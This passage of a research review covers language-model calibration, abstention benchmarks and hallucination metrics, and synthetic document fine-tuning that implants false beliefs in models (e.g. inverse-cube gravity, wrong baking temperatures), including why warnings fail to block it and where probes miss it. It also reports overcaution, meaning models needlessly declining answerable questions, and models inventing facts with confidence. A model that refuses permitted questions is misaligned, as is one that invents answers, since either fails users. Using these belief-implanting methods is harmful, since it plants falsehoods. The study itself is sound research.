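| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

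The university's own account, MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026), reports that calibration error fell by "up to 90 percent", which matches the HotpotQA result. On the other datasets the error fell by just over half, to 0.21, which is still large. The AUROC of 0.69 is also modest. The model learned to lower its confidence to about the right average, but it was often as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

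Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to write the same analysis of its uncertainty only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while an RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an ECE of 0.09. Skipping the analysis also more than halved the length of the responses.

RLCR's advantage was less clear when models were trained on maths problems. It lowered the ECE on maths from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but the second-model approach did equally well on ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR models' confidences in conflicting answers to the same question also added up to more than 1.

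### One reward for every tolerance of error

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for using the squared error in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, where they derive the same reward from the decision to abstain. They first tried a more literal approach, in which each training prompt stated a randomly chosen confidence threshold t and the penalty for errors that makes t the break-even point between answering and abstaining. The trained model hardly adjusted its refusals to t, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty.

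They then had the model state a confidence q, and a fixed rule gave the answer if q was at least t and abstained otherwise. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which again makes t the break-even point. They averaged the reward over all values of t from 0 to 1 instead of choosing one threshold. For a right answer, the thresholds up to q contribute q and those above it contribute q − q², for a total of 2q − q². For a wrong answer, the total is −q + (q − q²), or −q². Both totals equal the RLCR reward, c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Maximising this reward therefore optimises the model for all tolerances of error, weighted equally, without giving it each user's tolerance.

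Wu and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, on maths problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside the subject it had trained on. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | BeyondAIME calibration error | BeyondAIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA calibration error | SimpleQA AUROC |
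|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 6% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.43 | 0.70 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 44% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

On hard maths, the small model came close to GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, on calibration error and separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better, although it solved far fewer problems. Its SimpleQA result is weaker than Wu and colleagues' description suggests. They describe its calibration error of 0.46 as on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but Grok 4's was 0.31. The small model was right only 6% of the time, so an error of 0.46 implies an average confidence of roughly 50%. It matched Gemini because Gemini was badly overconfident too. The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 is better evidence that some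 of the skill carried over from maths to facts.

The training algorithm uses a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward while the model writes, and this prediction could also serve as a measure of confidence. The critic's final prediction had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, 0.06, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.67.

Wu and colleagues also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, although the training data marked only the final answer as right or wrong. If the overall confidence is the product of the step confidences, every step can remain overconfident. Ten steps at 0.8 each multiply to about 0.11, which is a reasonable overall confidence for a wrong solution even though no single step looks doubtful. Using the lowest step confidence instead encourages the model to give its weakest step a low confidence. This raised the AUROC for individual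 steps from 0.62 before training to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication.

### Giving a less precise answer

If a model gives an exact date of birth with a confidence of 0.3, the user knows the date may be wrong but not whether the model is sure of the year. Srinivas and colleagues found that base models rarely fall back on a more general answer. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can teach models to do this, though it works better for some models than others.

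Ellinger and Groh asked each model for the dates and places of birth and death of well-known people and sampled 20 answers to each question. The training target was the most precise value that at least 16 answers shared. If the answers disagreed about the day of Einstein's birth but agreed on 1879, the target was 1879. If too few answers agreed even on a general value, the target was "I don't know". These targets depended on agreement, not on the facts, so the training taught the model to express what it already produced consistently. For other subjects, where answers have no fixed levels of detail, they used the most precise correct answer that the model rated above 20 wrong alternatives.

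Accuracy alone would reward answers so vague that they are almost always right. Ellinger and Groh therefore gave a wrong answer −1, no answer 0, and a right answer a score between 0 and 1 that depends on how far it narrows down the possibilities. For a date that narrows a 1,000-year range to a period of Ω years, the score is

log(1000/Ω) / log(1000 × 365)

A correct answer scores 1 if it gives the exact day, about 0.54 if it gives the year, 0.36 for the decade and 0.18 for the century. A model that is certain of the year should name the day only if it has at least about a 77% chance of being right.

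The table gives the average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. The last column shows the scores from cutting every answer of the original model to one fixed level of detail, such as the year. Ellinger and Groh chose that level using the test results, which gives this method an advantage in the comparison.

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | Best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
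| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 |

For Ministral and Qwen, fine-tuning clearly beat the fixed level, so these models had learned more than just to give vaguer answers. Gemma, the largest model, would have done better if software had simply shortened its dates, and its score for places fell from 19.2 to 16.5.

On other subjects, all four models gave less precise answers more often when the original model had been less confident. Gemma's accuracy on question types absent from its training rose from 25% to 36%. However, an automatic comparison that ranked abstentions above wrong answers still favoured the original model. In most of the original's wins, fine-tuning had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the 16-of-20 rule may encourage models to answer too much, but they did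 not train models with other limits. The rule also accepts an error that the model repeats in 16 samples.

### Whether the words match the model's state

A model can learn to write "I'm 60% sure" the way it learns any other phrase. Yona and colleagues call stated uncertainty faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty. They define the model's own uncertainty by how likely it is to give a conflicting answer when asked again. Calibration instead compares confidence with the facts. A model that had learned the vaccine claim as a fact would be faithful if it stated the claim with complete confidence, but an RLCR reward would penalise that confidence because the claim is wrong.

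Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the more achievable goal, since everything needed to compute it is inside the model. They would also count only confident errors as hallucinations and treat a hedged error as a hypothesis. This would lower the count without making any statement more accurate, and it helps users only if they notice the hedge. Yona and colleagues respond to the objection that people prefer decisive answers by arguing that a model can flag a single date or line of code and leave the rest of its answer unhedged.

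Small chat models often report their own uncertainty poorly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion weights that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, even though their token probabilities help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

There is good evidence that stated confidence in larger models comes from an internal state. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a question and the model's own answer, then asked how confident it was. They copied the activation at the line break just after the answer from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it, and swaps between cases with similar confidence did not consistently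 shift it in either direction. The model had apparently computed its confidence by the end of the answer and retrieved it when writing the rating. The stored activations also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

That internal state may track the model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". Confidence ratings in words predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC across two datasets. For token probabilities, the difference was mostly close to zero. When Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities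 could explain, the rest still predicted the decision but was little better than chance at predicting correctness.

Stated confidence is therefore more than a matter of wording. It seems to describe how ready the model is to stand by an answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Once the analysis accounted for two measures of confidence, no remaining signal of correctness helped predict when a model abstained.

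Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models for faithfulness directly. The model gives a confidence for each sentence, and the main reward depends on how closely this matches the agreement between its sampled responses. Smaller rewards protect accuracy and calibration. The model also predicts what share of its confidences will turn out to be faithful. If it predicts F′ and the actual share is F, the algorithm calculates

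Z = 1 − (F′ − F)²

When a response is more faithful than average, the algorithm multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. Responses for which the model judged itself well therefore have more influence on the weights.

Training on 2,000 questions from PopQA raised the average faithfulness score on ten datasets, where 1 is perfect, from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve faithfulness. Without the self-prediction step, Llama still reached 0.77 but Qwen fell to 0.51, so how much that step helps depends heavily on the model. In a second stage, another language model turned the confidence numbers into phrases such as "probably" with almost no loss of faithfulness.

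A model could score well without reading its own state. Yona and colleagues warn that it could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, because rare names usually lead to conflicting answers. The gains on datasets unlike the training questions make a narrow shortcut less likely. A more direct test would be to repeat the activation swaps on the trained models and check whether their stated confidence still follows the activation when the name in the question stays the same.

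## How well current models recognise what they do not know

A model can lack an answer for three reasons. If nobody knows the answer, or the question assumes something false, the model should say so. If the question leaves out necessary information, as when someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight, the model should ask for it. If an answer exists but the model never learned it, such as the energy content of a ton of coal coke, the model should admit that it does not know. Models that handle one of these cases well often handle another badly, so the results of an abstention test depend heavily on which kinds of question it contains.

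### Unanswerable questions of many kinds

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that contain answerable questions and more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or ask for an opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, leave out a necessary detail or do not make clear what the user wants.

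Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, classified each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The definition of abstention is broad, since a response can count if it adds a caveat or points out which part of the question has no answer. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models did abstain, abstaining was usually correct.

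Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

Training for reasoning made abstention worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from, and the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in maths, the main focus of such training. The researchers made maths problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, but the reasoning models often invented the missing numbers and solved the problems anyway. Allowing one of them, s1.1, to reason for longer improved its accuracy on complete problems, but its abstention on incomplete ones stayed the same or got worse.

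The written reasoning often expressed doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain explicitly when it is not.

Training that rewards models according to whether their answers are right or wrong plausibly makes them less likely to decline to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3, an open family of models, released after each stage of training. The models declined less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers may have changed their rewards since then. A prompt describing when a model should not answer made both reasoning and ordinary models decline considerably more often.

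### Questions with a missing detail

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missing information by taking 142 factual questions with definite answers and removing the person or thing each question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" In May 2026 they put both versions of each question to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any responses.

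| Outcome | Complete question | Key detail missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The five models asked for clarification on between 31.7% and 35.9% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and more than half of those answers were wrong. When a model answered both versions of a question, it was less accurate on the incomplete one, so differences in difficulty between questions do not explain the lower accuracy. Of 469 such cases, the model was right only on the complete version in 97 and only on the incomplete version in 20.

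A model that answers with a tribe has assumed which chief the question means without saying so. Only 5.7% of answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Across the complete and incomplete versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.56.

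The 75.3% depends on how the researchers classified words. They put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so some of the answers in that 75.3% did include a weak warning. The prompt also asked for concise answers, and the researchers turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. Both choices may have made the models less likely to ask questions.

Both raters wrongly marked many requests for clarification as errors, and the researchers later relabelled 247 responses with the help of an AI model and published every change. Fourteen questions also referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. Without those questions, the error rate among answers still rose from 34.1% to 48.8%.

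### Invented names and terms

A test built on invented concepts needs no answer key, because any description of something that does not exist is false. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, created 62,411 such concepts by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and other combinations produced events such as "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names that never appear in a corpus of more than 2.6 trillion tokens. A later web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as real, and removing these did not change the findings.

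The questions are about whether a concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each response by whether it abstained, and its classifications agreed well with those of four human annotators. Responses that did not abstain counted as hallucinations. The table shows the percentage of responses about invented technical terms that were hallucinations.

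| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

Every model in the table did worse when asked what a term meant, which assumes the term exists, than when asked whether it existed. The most striking case is gpt-oss-20b, which wrongly accepted only 2.4% of the terms when asked whether they existed but explained the meaning of 41% when asked what they meant. It could evidently recognise most of these terms as unfamiliar, but often did not use that information when asked for a meaning. Gemini 3.6 Flash improved on Gemini 3.5 Flash only on the existence question.

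Reasoning models hallucinated more than most other models, but gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. That comparison excludes responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which happened more often at higher settings.

People rarely ask about invented concepts such as entermolecule chemistry, so testing models on them is useful mainly if the results predict behaviour on real but obscure subjects. Jung and Gonen asked eight models the same questions about rare concepts, which appear at most 15 times in the corpus, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare concepts and at 0.31 with the rate on common ones. When the models abstained, they also did so in similar ways for invented and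 rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typing error.

This is good evidence that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones when measuring how readily a model abstains. It is weaker evidence that they can do so when measuring errors, because a model that describes a rare real concept may be right. Jung and Gonen also read 64 abstaining responses and found false information in 17% of them. One model abstained when asked about a "Delta Air train crash", then described a different incident that never happened.

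A model can also do well on invented concepts by being reluctant to answer anything. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which abstained most often on the full set, also tended to abstain more on common real concepts. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores answering and abstaining together. Four fifths of its 1,200 questions are answerable and come from existing question sets, some with a distracting detail added. The rest are about invented people and objects, make unsupported connections between plausible things, or leave out the information needed to choose between two possibilities. A model's reliability is the share of all questions on which it either answers an answerable question correctly or abstains on an unanswerable one.

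| Model | Right on answerable questions | Needless abstentions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 6% | 92% | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44% | 4% | 94% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 36% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 0.1% | 11% | 0.35 |

Qwen3-8B abstained on the largest share of unanswerable questions, but it also declined more than a third of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral show that a fairly small model can abstain on nearly all unanswerable questions while avoiding most needless abstentions. Both were much worse at recognising their own errors on answerable questions, and Qwen3.5-9B answered about 46% of the answerable questions incorrectly instead of abstaining. The four models' stated confidence was also badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.42 to 0.57.

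The high abstention rates may partly reflect the style of the questions. A simple classifier that used only words and letter sequences could separate the unanswerable questions from the others with an AUROC of 0.98, so a model could do the same without using its knowledge. Abstention also depended on the prompt. A shorter prompt raised Llama's abstention on unanswerable questions from 11% to 73% and reduced its accuracy on the others only from 41% to 37%.

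### Answerable questions and the hallucination rate

Most users' questions do have answers, and the hard part for the model is recognising which ones it knows. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested this in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 difficult questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models answered without search tools and were told in the prompt that admitting they do not know is better than giving a wrong answer.

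A grading model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

An error lowers the score by as much as a correct answer raises it, so the break-even confidence for answering is 50%. The prompt does not state this threshold or ask the model how confident it is. The index therefore reflects how well a model decides when to answer, but it does not measure calibration.

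At launch in November 2025, the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation of the index and suggest a smaller penalty for errors. But if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, most of the models would have done better by declining every question.

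Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. Take two invented models that each face 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
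| Older model | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| Newer model | 80 | 15 | 5 | 15% | 16% | 75% |

The newer model gives half as many wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is higher because it guessed at 15 of the only 20 questions it did not get right. The rate measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer, but it does not measure how likely an answer is to be wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in late 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, and explained that a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance.

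The rate is also hard to compare between a strong and a weak model, because it covers different questions for each. The strong model's remaining questions were too hard even for it, while the weak model's include many easier ones.

Other tests define the hallucination rate differently. PhantomBench divides the number of errors by the number of questions, none of which has a right answer, and Know2Guess divides it by the number of answers given. The newer model's 15 errors could therefore give a rate of 15%, 16% or 75%, depending on the definition.

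### The latest models

The hallucination rate and the number of errors diverge in the same way across successive Claude models. The table combines figures from Jackson and colleagues, Artificial Analysis (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures, as are the hallucination rates for Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.2, which are approximate because of rounding.

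| Model | Test version and date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1, September 2026 | 65.4% | 22% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1, September 2026 | 67.2% | 24% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1, late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5, the hallucination rate rose by about 15 points, although wrong answers fell from 31% to 22% of all questions. This improvement came from higher accuracy rather than more abstention. Artificial Analysis (2026) also attributed Fable 5's rise to first place in June 2026 mainly to higher accuracy. Fable 5.1's right and wrong answers then each rose by 1.8 points, which left its index unchanged. Claude Opus 5, released in the summer of 2026, showed a similar pattern. Its index was 7 points higher than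 its predecessor's, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

Fable 5.2 did much better on both counts. Version 1.1 of the test, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the change is unlikely to explain the improvement. Some of the answers may have come from other Claude models, because Anthropic's system sends requests flagged by its safety filters to a different model.

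GPT-6.2 Astra is not in the top three on version 1.1 for index score, accuracy or hallucination rate. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, led the first version in early autumn 2026 with an index score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis.

Google's models have changed the most. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at 4% each. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% a year earlier. It was tested on different questions, but the fall is far too large for that to be the main reason. A low rate alone is not much of an achievement. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion weights, had the lowest rate on the first version, at 1%. It abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it did not get right, and because it is so small, it probably got few questions right.

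It is harder to determine whether caution led the Gemini 4 models to withhold correct answers. The three highest index scores, from 64 to 67, all belong to Fable 5.2 at different reasoning settings, so the two Gemini 4 models scored at most 64. Since they gave almost no wrong answers, they got no more than about 66% of questions right, against 79% for Fable 5.2. They may have known less, or withheld answers that would have been right. Fable 5.2 is ahead when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. For someone whom an error would harm several times as much as a correct answer would help, a Gemini 4 model could be the better choice.

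## What a model learns from text that is marked false

Karbasi and colleagues proved that correctly labelled falsehoods would help an idealised detector. But a language model receives such labels only as more text to predict, whether they are fact-checkers' verdicts or a satirical site's notice that its articles are jokes.

Suppose a document begins "The following article is false" and later states "Professional bakers set the oven to 450°F for cakes", although the usual temperature is 350°F. The training loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If training raises the probability of "450" from 0.05 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls from 3.0 to 0.1.

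The model can reach that lower loss in two ways. It may learn to predict 450 only after a warning and 350 everywhere else, or it may learn to predict 450 whenever the subject is cakes. If every training document about cake temperatures carries the warning, both ways give the same loss, because there is no document without a warning in which 450 is the wrong prediction. They differ only when a user asks about cakes with no warning in the context.

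### Implanting a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) first studied the effect of training on false documents that carried no warning. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. For each claim, they began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model then listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them.

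This produced 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, to predict the text as in pretraining. In most experiments they implanted one claim at a time. They tested 24 false claims of four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
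| Event after the model's training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the end of training | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Conflicts with reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical error that sounds plausible |
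| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

The researchers compared fine-tuning with prompting and model editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For model editing, they used AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to the weights that link a subject to a fact.

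### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They tested whether the model applies the claim in other tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim the way they represent true statements.

Researchers tested whether a model applied the cake claim by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and fine-tuned models tended to use their implanted claims in such tasks, though less so when the claims were egregiously false. Edited models often adopted one consequence of a claim without the rest.

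The researchers challenged models by telling them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, by asking them to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while fine-tuned models usually kept it and sometimes defended it with details from the invented documents, though they did abandon some egregious claims. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

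Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. Across reasoning lengths of up to about 1,200 tokens, the model rarely changed its position partway through. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but it still answered 450°F.

To test the models' activations, the researchers first used linear probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. Whether a claim had been implanted by prompting or by fine-tuning, the probes usually classified it as true and the fact it replaced as false. These probes therefore cannot distinguish a model that will drop the claim when challenged from one that will not.

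In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single Llama 3.1 8B model and left 20 other subjects alone. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but after synthetic document fine-tuning they missed every falsehood about events after the model's training and three of the five about earlier events. Even a successful probe does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. One probe relied partly on how "normal" a text seemed, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web pages do.

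*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) provides evidence that a model can represent a claim in its system prompt as false. Before fine-tuning, a measure of falsity in the model's activations averaged 0.534 for false claims in a marked section of the prompt and 0.007 for true ones. After a variant of synthetic document fine-tuning that trained the model to accept claims in that section, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. The model may have stopped treating the false claims as false, or training may have changed the representation so that the measure missed it. A simple measurement failure is less likely because there was still almost no difference between true and false claims after the measure was refitted to each trained model.

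Slocum and colleagues found that the success of fine-tuning depended on the number and variety of documents. Models typically began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and additional documents helped most with egregious claims. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly, but much less well when a task required the model to apply it.

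Plausibility mattered too. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Asking the model to rate plausibility predicted success poorly by comparison.

The results for events after the model's training need more caution than the others. The original model often gave answers consistent with the false claims about these events before fine-tuning, because the real events were surprising. It also declined to answer about half of the direct questions about them, and the scores leave out those responses. The results for earlier events and for subtle technical claims are better evidence that fine-tuning can replace something a model had learned.

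### Warnings in the training documents

Slocum and colleagues then added warnings to the training text. The simplest was one sentence at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false description and identified which parts were wrong. In other experiments, they told the models to pretend the claim was true. They tested the models without these warnings or instructions.

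| Addition to the training text | Effect on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| One-sentence warning in every document | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Longer warning identifying the errors | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Warning in every training chat | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Instruction to pretend, in every document | Prevented for egregious claims, partly reduced for others |
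| Instruction to pretend, in every training chat | Prevented for all grades |

The warnings failed even though the models could understand them. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, models easily found the warning and recognised that the documents were false. The original Llama model rated most of the unlabelled documents as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its answers. After training, models rated the documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original model did. For some of the more plausible claims, they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

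General information about synthetic document fine-tuning did not reduce models' belief in the implanted claims either. The researchers trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique before implanting the claims. For another set, they put the post in the system prompt after implanting them.

These results suggest that training mostly taught the model to predict the claim whether or not a warning was present. However, a model can learn to make some of its behaviour depend on a label. In the main experiments, each synthetic document began with a short tag, while the web pages had none. Models fine-tuned without the tag or the web pages often brought up the implanted subject when answering distantly related questions. Adding both made this much rarer, but the models still stated the claim when asked about it.

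A likely reason is that the model learned from the web pages what text without the tag usually looks like. Many of those pages did not mention the implanted subject, and few or none gave the correct cake temperature. If so, a warning might work better when the training data also include unlabelled documents that state the truth. Slocum and colleagues did not test this.

### Why pretending gave a different result

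In the chats that prevented belief, the system prompt contained the full false description, labeled it false and instructed the model to act as if it were true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed a part of the model used for role-play but not its ordinary answers. They think a model does not come to believe a claim when it can treat the training text as a character's words.

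This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments compared the models' answers after training. They did not locate the changes in the weights or show that the changes were to features related to role-play.

Another possible explanation is that the model had less to learn. A chat model can follow an instruction to pretend without further training, and here the system prompt supplied all the facts it needed. It could already predict much of each false answer, so the loss would be small and training would change the weights less. Having the facts in the context cannot be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised them and did not prevent the model from believing plausible claims. But that warning did not tell the model to use them. Comparing the training loss with and without the instruction to pretend would help test this explanation.

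The wording of a warning may also matter. In an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan found that a plain statement that a document was false did little to reduce fine-tuned models' belief in it. Belief fell significantly when a text of similar length instead attributed the document to a known fiction author or reported that a credible expert had called it false. gabeorosan suggests that models respond better to denials that resemble those in their earlier training text. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiments were early and gabeorosan planned to continue them.

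Models may still learn from fact-checks. The documents in the main warning experiments denied a claim briefly and then supported it for several hundred words. An article debunking the claim that the MMR vaccine is linked to autism may quote that claim once, but most of its sentences explain that large studies found no link, so next-word training also makes those true sentences more probable. A correction that states what is true should therefore work better than a warning attached to an otherwise unchanged falsehood.

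### Sources that have proved reliable

A label can influence what a model learns if earlier training has given the label a useful meaning. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), using the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned the model on questions about those people. Separate definitions linked each string to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra.

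Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, which stood in for its source. If a definition had the reliable tag, the answers to the training questions fitted the person it named, so the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". If it had the unreliable tag, the answers never fitted. The model could therefore predict answers better by using only the definitions with the reliable tag.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new strings, without any questions. All these definitions were correct, whichever tag they had. The model later answered questions about the new strings more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. It had predicted both kinds of definition almost equally well during training, so the difference was in how much it used them afterwards.

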